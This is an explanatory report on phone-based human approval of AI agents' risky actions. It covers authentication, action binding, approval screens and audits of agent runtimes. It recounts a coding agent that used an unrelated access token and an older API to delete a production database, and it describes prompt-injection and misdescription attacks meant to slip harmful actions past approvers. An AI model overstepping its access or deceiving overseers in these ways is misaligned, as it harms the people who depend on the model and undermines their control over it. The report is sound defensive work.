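# Phone approval of AI agents' high-risk actions: authentication, attack surface and operator burden

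## What phone approval is and why it is used for AI agents

Phone approval is a safeguard that requires a person's consent before an AI agent's risky action runs. An agent is an AI system that acts through tools, such as by sending payments, running commands or changing records. When it requests a risky action, a service called an approval gate holds the action, sends a question to the phone of the person entitled to answer (the approver), and lets the action run only if the approver says yes. The question travels out-of-band, meaning over a channel separate from the one the agent used for its request. The design depends on the agent having no control over that second channel.

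Actions that are hard to undo are candidates for human approval. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for governing agents inside companies, includes examples such as permanently blocking a bank account, restarting a safety-critical industrial process and releasing sensitive information to outsiders. Low-risk, reversible work goes ahead without human approval.

Many AI agents already ask a person for approval before acting. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) describes run-time approval as the only category of safeguard that pauses the agent and leaves the decision to a person. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites that survey as finding that 15 of 21 production agent systems rely on some form of it. The request usually appears in a chat window or terminal that the agent itself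 writes to. In a red-team exercise recounted in the second paper, an agent twice asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came, in the same conversation, from the person who had requested the reset, who did not own the system. Phone approval moves the request out of that conversation.

### A payment in five steps

Suppose a company has an agent that handles supplier invoices. One evening the agent requests a payment of 4,800 euros to a packaging supplier. The head of finance, who approves payments of that size, is on the train home.

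1. The agent sends the amount, the payee and the account number to the approval gate. It holds no bank credentials, so the gate is its only route to the money.
2. The gate compares the request with the company's rules. Payments above 1,000 euros need a person, so the gate stores the request and gives the agent nothing but a reference number.
3. The gate sends a push prompt, a notification to an enrolled phone app that asks the person to approve or refuse. The approval screen shows the head of finance who would receive how much, and in which account.
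4. She reads it, then approves with her fingerprint or refuses.
5. The gate checks that the answer came from her phone and belongs to this request. It then makes the payment it stored in step 2 and reports the outcome to the agent.

In the UPA design, a refusal ends the operation, while a request that times out either ends or stays on hold, depending on how the organisation has configured it. Either way, a supplier waits for payment if the head of finance has no phone signal to approve it.

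Commercial products work in roughly this way. Auth0, a company that sells login services, documents a process for agents that work in the background. The agent's backend submits a request, receives an identifier and keeps checking for a result while Auth0 notifies the user's phone. After approval, the next check returns an access token, a digital pass that the agent uses to complete the action itself. In the example, by contrast, the gate makes the stored payment and the agent never holds a token. Auth0 also lets developers choose whether the request includes structured details such as the sum and the recipient, so they can build an approval flow that shows only a generic question on the phone.

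### Three acts in one tap

The head of finance's tap does three jobs at once, and it is easy to get one of them and assume the other two.

Authentication is proving who you are. Under the *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the login rules from the US standards institute NIST, a person authenticates by proving that they possess and control something already tied to the account, such as a phone that holds a registered key.

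OWASP's *Authorization Cheat Sheet*, guidance for software developers from a security non-profit, follows NIST in defining authorisation as verifying that a requested action or service "is approved for a specific entity". Software normally does this automatically by looking up a role and granting or denying access. With an approval gate, a person makes the decision instead, one action at a time. In the UPA design, the agent can start an operation, but the organisation keeps the authority to let it run.

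Confirmation means checking the details of a transaction. The *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) describes how this works. It comes from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, which are signing keys that a person's device holds and that each work with only one site or service. The service that will carry out the transaction sends the user the details as it sees them and collects an answer for that transaction alone. This establishes that the user intended that transaction, not just that a user took part.

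Each act can happen without the others. When the head of finance opens her payments app, she authenticates without authorising anything. If her phone shows only "Your agent requests approval" and she taps yes, she has authorised a payment without seeing the amount. A purchasing clerk can confirm every figure by comparing the invoice with the order, but has no authority to release the money.

NIST also uses the term "authentication intent" for the requirement that a person do something, such as press a button, during login. This is meant to stop malware on a computer from using the login device without its owner's knowledge. The button press proves that a person meant to authenticate, but it carries no information about a payment.

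People who confuse logging in with approving a transaction can be tricked into authorizing fraud. OWASP's *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* warns that malware can take the challenge from a fraudulent transfer and show it to a bank customer, who answers it believing it is for something else. OWASP recommends making the two steps look and feel different, and telling people plainly what they are signing.

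### From login codes to agents

Banks learned this over about twenty years, starting with the second factor, a proof of identity required on top of the password, typically a changing code from a small device. In *The Failure of Two-Factor Authentication* (2005), the security writer Bruce Schneier argued that these devices, which had existed for at least two decades, addressed outdated threats. A changing code stops an eavesdropper from reusing an intercepted code later, but it does much less against an attacker who is active during the session. The Register's *Banks 'wasting millions' on two-factor authentication* (2005) described his example of a fake bank site that passes the customer's details to the real bank as they are typed, forwards the customer's own transactions, and adds some of the attacker's.

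Schneier's *Hacking Two-Factor Authentication* quotes a report on Ferma, a bank customer that lost money even though it used a device that issued a new six-digit code every 30 or 60 seconds. The thieves' software waited until the account holder was online to issue transfers. By 2012, malware inside the browser could change the details a customer entered and hide the missing money. *The Failure of Two-Factor Authentication* (Schneier, 2012) argues that the answer "is to authenticate the transaction, not the person."

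European law adopted this idea for payments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires that the payer see the amount and the payee when a bank has to apply strong authentication to a remote payment. The authentication code must be specific to both, and changing either one invalidates it. The regulation's term for this is dynamic linking.

The bank may not require strong authentication for the 4,800-euro payment. The same regulation lets banks skip it when the payee is on a list of trusted beneficiaries that the payer set up earlier. They can also skip it for later payments in a series with the same amount and payee, and for some dedicated corporate payment systems that regulators judge equally secure. A payment to a regular supplier could well qualify for one of these exemptions, so a company that wants a person to review its agent's payments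 may have to arrange that itself.

An approver may also know less about an agent's request than about one she started herself. A bank customer who confirms a transfer started it a minute earlier and remembers what it was for. The head of finance may first hear of the packaging invoice from her phone. She then has no recent intention of her own to compare with the screen, so she must rely on what it shows and any records she can reach. Login rules also don't fully fit agents' requests. NIST no longer accepts phone prompts that a person can answer just by approving, because people worn down by repeated prompts may approve one to make them stop. It now requires the person to transfer a code from one channel to the other. This assumes the person is at the screen where the request began, but an agent's request often begins on a server at night.

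### A deletion that nobody confirmed

An incident at PocketOS shows what can happen when an agent's actions don't need approval. PocketOS sells car-rental businesses software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the incident to 24 April 2026. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane, gives the fullest account. A coding agent, the Cursor tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing. It encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted PocketOS's data. In a file unrelated to the task, it found an access token that Crane's team had created for managing web domains. It used the token to send a single command, which Railway's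 interface carried out without requiring confirmation. The production database was gone in nine seconds, and the backups stored with it appeared to be gone too.

Crane calls the agent's later account a confession, in which it "admits" to having guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. A language model generated that text in reply to an accusing question, so it is weak evidence of why the deletion happened. The sequence of events is better supported, because the host's account agrees with it. Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, confirms that the agent found a token on the user's machine and called the deletion command directly. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited to particular operations, but Abdelwahab says that narrower ones existed, and concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice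 obvious.

Railway's system authenticated the token, which carried authority over the whole account, but nobody confirmed that the owner wanted to delete this production volume. Crane's first demand afterwards was for confirmation "that cannot be auto-completed by an agent", such as typing the volume's name, out-of-band approval, SMS or email. However, an agent can type a volume's name as easily as it can send the deletion command, and NIST bars email from out-of-band authentication because a password alone may open the mailbox and messages can be intercepted or rerouted on the way.

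An approval gate would have caught the command if it had been built into the deletion service itself, but not if it had been built into Railway's dashboard or its newer tools for agents. Abdelwahab points out that Railway already had protections in those tools, and the agent bypassed them by calling an older interface. A prompt naming a production volume, sent to Crane while his agent was supposed to be working in staging, would have given him the chance to refuse.

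Railway instead recovered the data and extended its dashboard's 48-hour recovery period for deleted volumes to the older interface. A recovery period may well be the better safeguard for deletions, because it interrupts nobody and works even when the person in charge is asleep. It helps less when money has gone to a stranger's account or a confidential file has been sent outside the organization, and the argument for requiring approval first is strongest in those cases.

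### Which threats it can address

The table shows how the safeguard applies to the supplier payment. Prompt injection, in the second row, is text planted in material the agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions.

| Threat | In the example | What phone approval can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agent error | The agent misreads the invoice and requests 48,000 euros | Stop it, if the approver notices the amount |
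| Prompt injection | Hidden text in the invoice sends the money to another account | Stop it, if the screen shows the real account and the approver checks it |
| Stolen agent credentials | An outsider with a copy of the agent's access key requests a payment | Stop it, if the key opens no route around the gate |
| Compromised computer | Malware on the agent's machine alters the request | Stop it, if the gate and the phone are out of the malware's reach |
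| Deceived approver | A caller posing as the supplier has told her to expect new bank details | Nothing: she approves in good faith |
| Dishonest approver | The approver controls the receiving account | Nothing: she knows what she is approving |
| Action that triggers no request | The rules treat the payment as routine, or the agent finds another way to pay | Nothing: no prompt reaches her |

The reason to use a separate device is that the agent's computer may be compromised, but experimental support for this is limited. Kodathala and colleagues built an approval gate with a phone and compared it with a trustworthy prompt on the agent's own machine. The two gave the same result in 137 of 140 scenario comparisons. The other three differed because only the phone version let users approve similar requests in advance. They write that the second device "adds nothing measurable". However, their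 simulated attacker controlled the agent but never the machine's display, so they did not test the one situation in which a phone should help. They still defend the phone because it keeps the decision away from any code that takes over the host and can produce a signed record for a third party to check. The browser malware Schneier described is older evidence that altered displays do occur.

The study also excludes some dangers, including a compromised phone and leaks of information that the agent is allowed to read without asking. Reading a file does not necessarily trigger an approval prompt, even when the file itself is valuable.

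### Six premises

Phone approval is meant to ensure that a high-risk action runs only if the person entitled to decide on it wanted it to run. Six conditions must be met for this to work.

1. The approval covers exactly the action shown. A yes to 4,800 euros for the packaging supplier cannot release a different sum or reach a different account.
2. The agent cannot supply the approval. Neither the agent nor an intruder who has taken it over can answer the prompt or reuse an old answer.
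3. The entitled person gave it, and not a colleague who picked up her unlocked phone or somebody who registered a phone in her name.
4. That person checked it. Push fatigue, which means approving because of the number or persistence of prompts, is the best-known way for this to fail.
5. That person was not deceived. She can compare every digit of the account number with the invoice and still be wrong, if the invoice is forged.
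6. The dangerous actions are the ones that trigger a request, and the operator burden is bearable. Operator burden is the time, interruption and delay that requests cost the people who answer them and the work that waits.

Kodathala and colleagues combine the first two into a single criterion, that an approval is worth having only if someone who has taken over the agent cannot generate it and it is valid only for the action that then runs. Engineers can test both conditions against software, and largely have. Kodathala and colleagues call independence from the agent necessary but not sufficient, because a person can still approve a harmful action that the screen displays truthfully. Their approvers were simulations and language models, so the study provides no evidence on how often real people check or how often they are fooled.

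The fourth and sixth premises are in tension. If a company requires approval for more dangerous actions, the agent can take fewer of them without asking, but each added prompt gives the head of finance another reason to stop reading the prompts.

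## Tying an approval to one exact action

When the head of finance approves a payment of 4,800 euros, her approval should release that payment and no other. Tying an approval to one exact action, called binding, stops anyone from using her approval for a different payment. Binding cannot help if her screen described the wrong payment, so someone also has to make sure the description is accurate.

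### Asking by phone with CIBA

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard way for software to ask a person for approval on a separate device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) sets out the steps. It was written for the OpenID Foundation, which is responsible for the login standard that CIBA extends. Auth0's process for background agents uses CIBA. Some vendor pages mistakenly call CIBA "RFC 9126", which is the number of a different specification, Pushed Authorization Requests.

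The specification's examples are a call centre, a bank counter and a payment terminal. In each, as with an agent's request, the person may not control the machine where the request begins.

If the company used CIBA for the supplier payment instead of its own approval gate, the agent's backend would communicate with an OpenID provider, a server that can identify the company's users and reach their phones.

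1. **Request.** The backend proves its own identity to the provider and asks for an approval. It has to identify the head of finance in exactly one way, for instance by her email address or phone number.
2. **Identifier.** The provider immediately returns a request identifier that is too long and random to guess, along with the number of seconds for which it is valid.
3. **Prompt.** The provider contacts her phone.
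4. **Answer.** She authenticates, then approves or refuses.
5. **Token.** The backend exchanges the identifier for an access token. The provider first checks that it issued the identifier to this backend, and the identifier stops working once the exchange succeeds.
6. **Expiry.** If she does not answer in time, the identifier expires and the backend has to start again. A refusal produces a different error from an expiry, so the software can tell a no from a missed prompt.

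The specification's sample response gives the user 120 seconds to answer. That may be enough at a petrol pump, but the head of finance could miss the deadline while her train is in a tunnel. The backend can request a longer period, and the provider decides whether to grant it.

The backend can collect its token in three ways, none of which changes what the head of finance has approved. It has to specify one when it registers with the provider. In poll mode, the backend repeatedly checks for a result, waiting at least five seconds between attempts unless the provider sets another interval. In ping mode, the provider notifies the backend when a result is ready, and the backend then fetches the token. In push mode, the provider sends the token straight to an address the backend has already registered. Push saves a step, but the backend no longer has to prove its identity to collect the token.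 The specification therefore requires the provider to include hashes (short fingerprints) of the token, which let the backend detect tampering.

CIBA makes the request identifier single-use but has no such rule for the access token. The access token in the specification's example lasts 120 seconds and comes with a refresh token, which software can use to get more access tokens. If the company wants each tap to release only one payment, the payment service has to enforce that.

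### Saying what the approval is for

A basic CIBA request can reach the phone without any description of the payment. The specification allows an optional binding message, a short text shown on both devices, and gives the code "W4SCT" as an example. A driver who sees that code on the pump and on her phone knows that the request came from that pump. The head of finance has no second screen to compare it with, so the code doesn't help her.

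A developer could write "Pay 4,800 EUR to packaging supplier" in the binding message instead. But the backend supplies that text, and CIBA does not require the resulting token to match it. A compromised backend could send an accurate message and then use the token for something else, if the token's permissions are broad enough.

Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, provide a more useful addition, published as RFC 9396. OAuth, the framework that CIBA builds on, normally describes permissions with short labels called scopes. A scope can express "may make payments", but it is a poor fit for one payment of a certain sum to a certain account. Rich Authorization Requests add structured details, which can accompany a CIBA request. Adapted from the specification's example, the supplier payment would look like this:

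```
{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": { "currency": "EUR", "amount": "4800.00" },
  "creditorName": "Packaging supplier",
  "creditorAccount": { "iban": "[supplier's account number]" }
}
```

The server that issues the token must reject details that it does not recognise or that have missing or invalid fields. When it asks for consent, it must show what the software is requesting. It must also pass the approved details to the payment service, for example inside the token. The payment service can then refuse a token for 4,800 euros to the supplier if the agent tries to pay anyone else.

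This ties the approval to one exact action, provided that the payment service makes the comparison. The specification leaves much of that work to each deployment. It defines no standard way to compare two sets of details, because the meaning of a field depends on the service. For example, permission to write may include permission to read in one system but not in another. *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling* (Zehavi, 2026), a draft extension, notes that the standard also lacks a way to describe what each type of request should contain, so developers have to agree on this separately. Each deployment also decides how the details look on the phone.

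The backend still writes the details. If hidden text in the invoice has already changed the account number, the details will accurately describe a payment to the attacker's account, and the head of finance has to notice that the account is wrong.

### Dynamic linking in European payments

Europe's dynamic linking rule requires banks to tie the authentication code to the amount and payee when they have to apply strong authentication to a remote payment. Under the European Commission's regulation, banks may accept each code only once, and nobody should be able to forge a code or derive a new one from an old one. Banks must also protect the integrity of the information on the payer's screen throughout the process, so a correct code does not satisfy the rule if malware can change the amount the payer sees.

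The preamble, in the Official Journal of the European Union (2018), lets banks choose among one-time passwords, digital signatures and other cryptographic methods. The European Banking Authority (EBA) has confirmed that the payer's own device does not have to compute the code, so a bank can comply without the phone signing anything. Its servers can generate a code for the 4,800-euro payment, send it to the customer with the payment details and, when the code comes back, check that the payment has not changed.

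The rule is less strict for batches. If the head of finance approves 20,000 euros for five suppliers at once, the code must be specific to the total and the five payees, but need not be specific to each supplier's share. An agent could change the split without violating that wording if the total stayed the same, so a company that cares about the individual sums should tie the code to those too.

The 2018 rule still applies, although the European Union is replacing the payments law behind it. The Council, which represents national governments, adopted its position on a new Payment Services Regulation on 29 October 2026. Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) reported on 19 November that the European Parliament had not yet adopted the text. The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028* (2026) gives 14 December 2026 as the provisional date for Parliament's vote. Most of the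 regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force, probably in late 2028 or early 2029.

Under the agreed text, strong authentication must not depend solely on a smartphone, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*. Banks will have to offer customers another way to approve payments.

Amount and payee describe most of what matters in a supplier payment, but deleting a database or emailing a contract involves neither. Agents need a kind of binding that works for any action.

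### Signing a description of the whole action

Kodathala and colleagues built such an approval gate, called Agent Step-Up (ASU). They do not claim the idea as their own, since several earlier designs already tie an approval to a fingerprint of the operation. With ASU, the supplier payment would work like this.

1. **Describe the action.** The gate turns the agent's request into a structured record. This contains the tool, the kind of effect (such as paying, sending or deleting), every argument, every recipient or account, the user, the session and an expiry time. It leaves out any explanation that the agent wrote.
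2. **Compute a hash.** A hash is a short string calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two records with the same one. The gate calculates *h* = H(JCS(Δ)). Here Δ is the record, H is the standard hash function SHA-256, and JCS is a set of rules for writing a record so that the same content always produces the same text.
3. **Create a challenge.** The gate combines *h* with an identifier for this approval and a random number that it uses only once. It then hashes the combination, which gives the challenge that the phone will sign.
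4. **Sign it.** The phone shows the payment. After the head of finance uses her fingerprint, her passkey signs the challenge together with the web address of the site that sent it.
5. **Run the stored action.** The gate checks the signature. When the agent next presents its reference number, the gate marks the approval as used and makes the payment it stored at the start.

In the last step, if the agent sends different arguments with the payment's reference number, their hash does not match the approved one and the gate runs nothing. The gate also marks the approval as used in one indivisible operation, so two simultaneous attempts cannot both succeed.

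The hash is useful only if the description is strict. ASU gives each tool a fixed list of permitted arguments and refuses any request that includes others. A request can contain at most one amount and one currency, so it is clear which sum the approver should check. ASU also converts file paths, web addresses and email addresses to a standard form before hashing them.

When a separate service has to carry out the action, ASU can issue a short-lived token that contains the hash, the service's name and a unique number. The service checks all three and accepts the token only once, so the token is single-use, like the request.

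The gate adds negligible computing time. On a laptop, it typically took 3.5 milliseconds to hold a request and 3.4 milliseconds to check a passkey approval, not counting network delays or the time a person needs to decide.

Kodathala and colleagues also checked the design with Tamarin, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks and can prove that none exists in the model. They tested 53 statements about ASU and weaker alternatives, and all came out as expected. The proof that an action runs only if the person approved it assumes that she decides from the trusted part of the screen, that nobody else can register the first passkey in her name, and that the web page shows the same action it sends to the passkey for signing. When the researchers removed any one of these assumptions, Tamarin found an attack.

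#### Approving several actions at once

ASU reconciles standing grants with binding by having the approver sign the grant's limits as well. A standing grant is an approval given once that covers later actions within stated limits. If the head of finance ticks "allow similar" on the supplier payment, the gate builds a grant from the payment she has just approved and includes the grant's hash in the challenge. The grant can let the amount vary up to a cap and free text vary up to a set length, but the account stays fixed. The grant also has a maximum number of uses, a total cap and an expiry time, and it works for only one tool in one session.

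She then approves a defined set of payments instead of one, so a mistake costs more. In Kodathala and colleagues' simulations, attacks that tried to stretch a grant to a new recipient succeeded against a careless approver 30 per cent of the time without ASU's grant option and 70 per cent of the time with it. One careless yes to a grant also approved its later uses. For a simulated approver who read the main details of each request, the option cut the success rate from 20 per cent to zero.

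### Tokens and signatures as evidence

CIBA and ASU leave different evidence of an approval. A CIBA approval normally ends with a bearer token, which anyone holding it can use. Fernandez and colleagues advise developers who use push mode to consider tying tokens to a particular client's key, so that a thief cannot use a stolen one. Rich Authorization Requests can limit what the token authorizes, but neither measure produces a signature from the approver.

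If the head of finance later denies approving the payment, a company using CIBA can show an auditor the provider's logs. The token may also contain the payment details and the provider's own digital signature, which is evidence that the provider recorded an approval. The auditor has to trust that the record is correct.

With ASU, the company can show the auditor the payment record, the approval data and the passkey's signature. A passkey has a private key, which stays with her device, and a public key, which anyone may have. The auditor recomputes the hash from the record and uses the public key to check the signature, without relying on the company's word. If a single digit of the account number has changed, the check fails. The company has to keep the full record because nobody can recover the payment from its hash.

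Some systems protect their records with a secret key that two parties share. Each party can detect changes by outsiders, but an auditor cannot tell which party created a record, since either could have. Kodathala's earlier gateway for agents had this limitation, and ASU uses passkeys partly to remove it.

A company may not need evidence of this quality for a 4,800-euro invoice. Such evidence matters more when the approver and the gate's operator could end up in a dispute, for instance when a bank holds a customer responsible for a payment her agent requested.

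### What the signature does not prove

The signature proves that the head of finance's passkey signed a particular record, but not that she saw that record. She sees only what the web page shows her, because a passkey signs the challenge without displaying it. Even if displayed, the challenge would look like random characters.

In an example from Kodathala and colleagues' formal analysis, an agent requests a payment of 500 to an attacker but explains it as "send 5 to alice". If the person approves it based on that explanation, her passkey produces a valid signature for the payment of 500. An auditor who checked the signature later would find nothing wrong.

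They therefore distinguish the claim that the device signed the record, which anyone with the public key can verify, from the claim that the person consented to its contents. The second claim also depends on the page showing the record accurately and on her reading the right part of it. If the company that operates the gate also controls the page, the signature cannot settle a dispute over whether the page was accurate.

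### Who should write the approval screen

The approval gate, rather than the agent, should generate the description that the approver relies on, because the gate already holds the exact action. If the agent wrote the description, an attacker controlling it could show the expected payment while requesting a different one, and even a well-behaved agent could misdescribe what it is about to do.

Moving the question to a phone does not solve this by itself. The answer travels over a separate channel, but if the phone displays a summary that the agent wrote, the agent still controls what the approver appears to be approving. Kodathala and colleagues tested a case in which a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss and the agent adds a hidden second recipient. All 15 language models acting as approvers accepted the request when they saw the agent's description, which mentioned only the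 boss, and refused it when they saw a screen that the gate had generated from the actual email, with both addresses in the title.

A good approval screen has to make different actions look different. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools, includes a feature for asking users questions. In its basic form, the feature passes on whatever text the tool's server supplies. Kodathala and colleagues used it to request approval for a payment of 10 to one account and a payment of 10,000 to another. The two requests were byte-for-byte identical, and both payments went through after the user's software accepted them. The protocol's documentation directs sensitive requests to a different mode, so this is mainly a warning to developers who use the basic form for payments.

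ASU's screen follows several rules that other designers could copy.

- The title names every recipient, account, web address and file that the action affects.
- Each value appears exactly as the gate will use it, and the screen marks characters that would otherwise be invisible.
- Long values appear in shortened form with a warning and a button to show the rest.
- Names that the agent chose appear in a separate area, where they cannot pass for the gate's own labels.
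- The agent's explanation stays folded away under a label that says it may be false.

For the supplier payment, the head of finance would first see the amount and the account number, with a note if the company had never paid that account before. One more tap would show the agent's explanation of why the invoice is due.

The approver should see more than the amount and the account when the action has other important parts. Kodathala and colleagues tested a screen that, like a traditional bank confirmation, showed only the payee and amount. It left out details such as the subject and text of an email. When a simulated approver read the main details and the agent described its actions honestly, 20 per cent of attacks succeeded with this screen, compared with 6 per cent with the full screen.

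More detail gives an approver more to read, and some of it will look odd to her even when nothing is wrong.

### Two designs that already bind approvals

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is built for purchases by agents. As Kodathala and colleagues describe it, the user sees the purchase on a trusted display and then signs a mandate, which is a record of it. For purchases made while the user is absent, the user can sign an open mandate that limits details such as the payee and the budget. The researchers attacked the protocol's reference code, and it rejected every attempt they ran against the binding between mandate and purchase. For example, the code checks the payee's identifier instead of the displayed name, so a misleading name cannot redirect the money.

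The sample approval screen was weaker. It shows the name the merchant chose, but the signature covers the merchant's identifier, so two merchants could look the same to the user. The protocol enforces a total budget only if the developer keeps a running sum of past purchases. Without one, two payments that each fit the budget can exceed it together. Kodathala and colleagues treat both as problems with sample code or with how developers use it, because the signed mandate itself was not broken.

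Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit covers actions of any kind. Its approval design, Architecture Decision Record (ADR) 0030 from June 2026, hashes the whole action, accepts each approval only once, and blocks the action if any check fails. A language model's opinion cannot replace a required human approval. Kodathala and colleagues call it the strongest outside design they tested. Changing an action after approval caused a mismatch, and the toolkit refused to run the changed action.

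They did find a problem with how it writes decimal numbers. Three of five sample values would produce a different hash in checking software written in another programming language. The exact format of the record matters because a mismatch like this would probably make a company's own software reject a valid approval, though that wouldn't let anyone approve the wrong payment.

A company could use ADR 0030 to make sure that only the approved payment runs, but it would have to build the approval screen itself. ADR 0030 also does not have the approver sign the action, so the company would need another way to prove to an outsider that the head of finance had approved it.

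### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Most developers use a runtime, the software framework that runs the agent and can pause it for approval, rather than build an approval gate from scratch. Kodathala and colleagues tested nine runtimes and reviewed the code of a tenth, OpenClaw. CrewAI and AutoGen each offer two kinds of approval, so there are twelve sets of results. The researchers could measure binding in eight of the twelve. Three passed, one passed in part and four failed.

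| Approval feature | Binding | What the tests found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Pass | Rejects a resumed run if the arguments differ from the approved ones |
| AutoGen, approval for running code | Pass | Runs exactly the code that the approver accepted |
| MCP Python SDK | Pass | Keeps the arguments on the server |
| Google ADK | Partial | Rejected all five mismatched approvals, but someone able to edit its stored sessions could change the action |
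| LangGraph | Fail | The action could change after approval |
| Agno | Fail | The action could change after approval |
| Pydantic AI | Fail | The action could change after approval |
| CrewAI, check before each tool call | Fail | The action could change after approval, though the researchers rate the gap as minor |

A failure here means only that someone with access to the program's ordinary controls could change what runs after a person has approved an action. A company could close part of the gap by letting only a trusted service resume paused runs, and it could add its own check that the action has not changed. But a developer may wrongly assume that the built-in pause already does this.

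The MCP software passes the binding test because it keeps the arguments on the server, where nobody can swap them after approval. But it also produced the two identical requests for 10 and 10,000, so binding alone doesn't ensure that a request shows the approver which action they are approving.

In five of the rows, an approval worked only once in a normal run, but the action could happen again if someone restored the run to an earlier state. The AutoGen and CrewAI features in the table avoided this by asking for approval again on every call. The researchers tested seven rows for floods of requests, and none limited the number of pending requests.

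According to the researchers' reading of the code, no runtime produced an approval record that an outsider could verify. Most stored the decision as a yes or no. Anyone who can edit that storage can presumably change the decision.

The audit does not cover Claude Code, Codex CLI or Cursor, three widely used coding agents, because the researchers wrote test procedures for them but did not run the tests. The results also apply only to the versions tested. In Agno, for example, the binding problem remained in the newest release tested, which came after the versions listed in an earlier public report.

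### Trials with simulated approvers

Kodathala and colleagues' experiments involved only computer programs and language models, with no human subjects, so the results show what a design makes possible but not how people would respond.

The researchers ran 27,108 scripted trials in which a hostile agent tried to get a harmful action past an approval gate. They used the same gate throughout and switched off different protections to see what each contributed. They judged success by a mock record of what had actually happened, not by what the agent reported.

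Four of the scripted attacks took place after the person had approved something, for instance by using her approval for a different action. All four succeeded every time when the approval was for a whole session and named no action, but none succeeded against ASU, which ties each approval to one exact action. This result depends little on assumptions about people, because the software compares hashes after the person has finished her part.

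The researchers then tested the approval screen with AgentDojo, a public collection of agent tasks and prompt injection attacks. They combined tasks and attacks into 609 pairs. In each pair, the agent claimed to be doing the user's task but requested the attacker's action.

| Simulated approver | Screen written by the agent | Screen generated by ASU | ASU without the agent's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
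| Compares the screen with the user's task | 0.54 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Trusts the agent's words whenever they appear | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.05 |

For an approver who compared the screen with the task, the generated screen reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 0.54 to 0.03. The remaining successes all came from actions that the gate's rules allowed without requiring approval. In the banking tasks, which are closest to the supplier payment, the share fell from 0.67 to zero.

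The second row matters at least as much to a designer. An approver who believed the agent's explanation gained nothing from the accurate details beside it. Removing the explanation lowered the rate to 0.05. A company could reasonably leave the explanation out, at least for payments, although the approver may then find it harder to tell why the agent made the request.

The fall to 0.03 is a best case, because the simulated approver in the first row compares the entire screen with the one the task should have produced. In effect, it already has the right answer. Kodathala and colleagues call this circular and treat it as an upper bound on what a person could do. The head of finance did not request the packaging payment herself, so she has no correct screen to compare against.

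The researchers also simulated a less reliable approver, which read only the main details and missed differences at rates they chose. For example, it missed a change to the name part of an email address 20 per cent of the time. In the scripted trials, this approver let misdescribed actions through every time with the agent's text and 10 per cent of the time with ASU. The AgentDojo result points in the same direction, but the 10 per cent figure depends largely on the chosen rates.

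The scenarios may also make ASU look more secure than it is, because ASU's designers wrote them and the hostile agent used only one technique in each. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker who tried everything would probably do better against the weaker designs and might find weaknesses in ASU that these tests missed.

### Language models as approvers

Some companies now let a language model answer approval requests in place of a person. Kodathala and colleagues tested 15 models from nine companies in this role. For each decision, the model saw the user's original request and one action, drawn from 23 harmful actions and 11 harmless ones that looked slightly unusual. The researchers showed each action in three ways: with only the agent's description, with ASU's screen, and with ASU's screen minus the agent's explanation. They collected 6,120 decisions.

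The models caught 30 per cent of the harmful actions when given the agent's description and 98 per cent when given ASU's screen. Every model improved with the screen, and the lowest rate with it (90 per cent) was above the highest rate without it (52 per cent).

The low score is weak evidence of how careful the models were, because some of the descriptions gave no sign of the harmful part, and one harmful action had exactly the same description as a harmless one. No approver, human or machine, could have told those two apart. This is the main reason to generate the approval screen from the action itself. Otherwise the approver may lack the information she needs, however closely she reads.

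ASU's screen also led the models to refuse 16% of the harmless actions, compared with none when they saw only the agent's description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used dummy text such as "<report placeholder>" for the contents of emails and files. ASU's screen displayed this text, and in 88 of the 103 refusals the stated reason was that the agent was sending a placeholder instead of the real report. Without those 88, the rate would have been about 2%.

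The same flaw could have inflated the catch rate, since a model might refuse a harmful email only because of the placeholder text. The researchers found that the models would still have caught 92% of the harmful actions if every refusal that mentioned the placeholder were counted as a miss.

Unlike the simulated approver that trusted the agent's words, the models did not seem to be misled by the explanation when they also saw ASU's screen. Removing the explanation changed at most two of 34 decisions for any model. Assuming the same of people would be risky.

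With ASU's screen, the models did worst when the agent had replaced a value with a plausible alternative in plain view. They caught 88% of these substitutions. The screen accurately showed the wrong value, but some models accepted it anyway.

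## Keeping the approval channel out of the agent's reach

Binding ensures that an approval releases only one payment, but it doesn't help if the agent can give the approval itself. Whether the agent can do this depends on what it controls, and the number of devices involved is a poor indicator of that.

Kodathala and colleagues start by listing everything within the agent's reach, including its memory, every tool it can use, every chat it can read or write in, the computer it runs on, and any password or key on that computer. An approval is independent of the agent only if an attacker who controls all of this still cannot read or forge the approver's answer, respond in her place, change what she sees or reuse an old approval. For example, a passkey on the head of finance's laptop counts as a second factor when she logs in to a website, but it does not make her approvals independent of an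 invoice agent running on the same laptop.

Kodathala and colleagues audited agent runtimes and marked every built-in approval feature as failing on independence, because the agent can reach the code that handles the operator's answer. They inferred this from how the software works and did not measure it.

NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets a similar rule for logins. It defines an out-of-band device as a physical device that the person controls and that communicates with the login service over a separate, secondary channel. Both channels may end on the same device, provided that the device doesn't pass information from one to the other without the person's participation. For example, someone logging in to her bank on her phone can receive a code on the same phone, read it and type it in. If an app reads the code and enters it without her, the channels are no longer separate.

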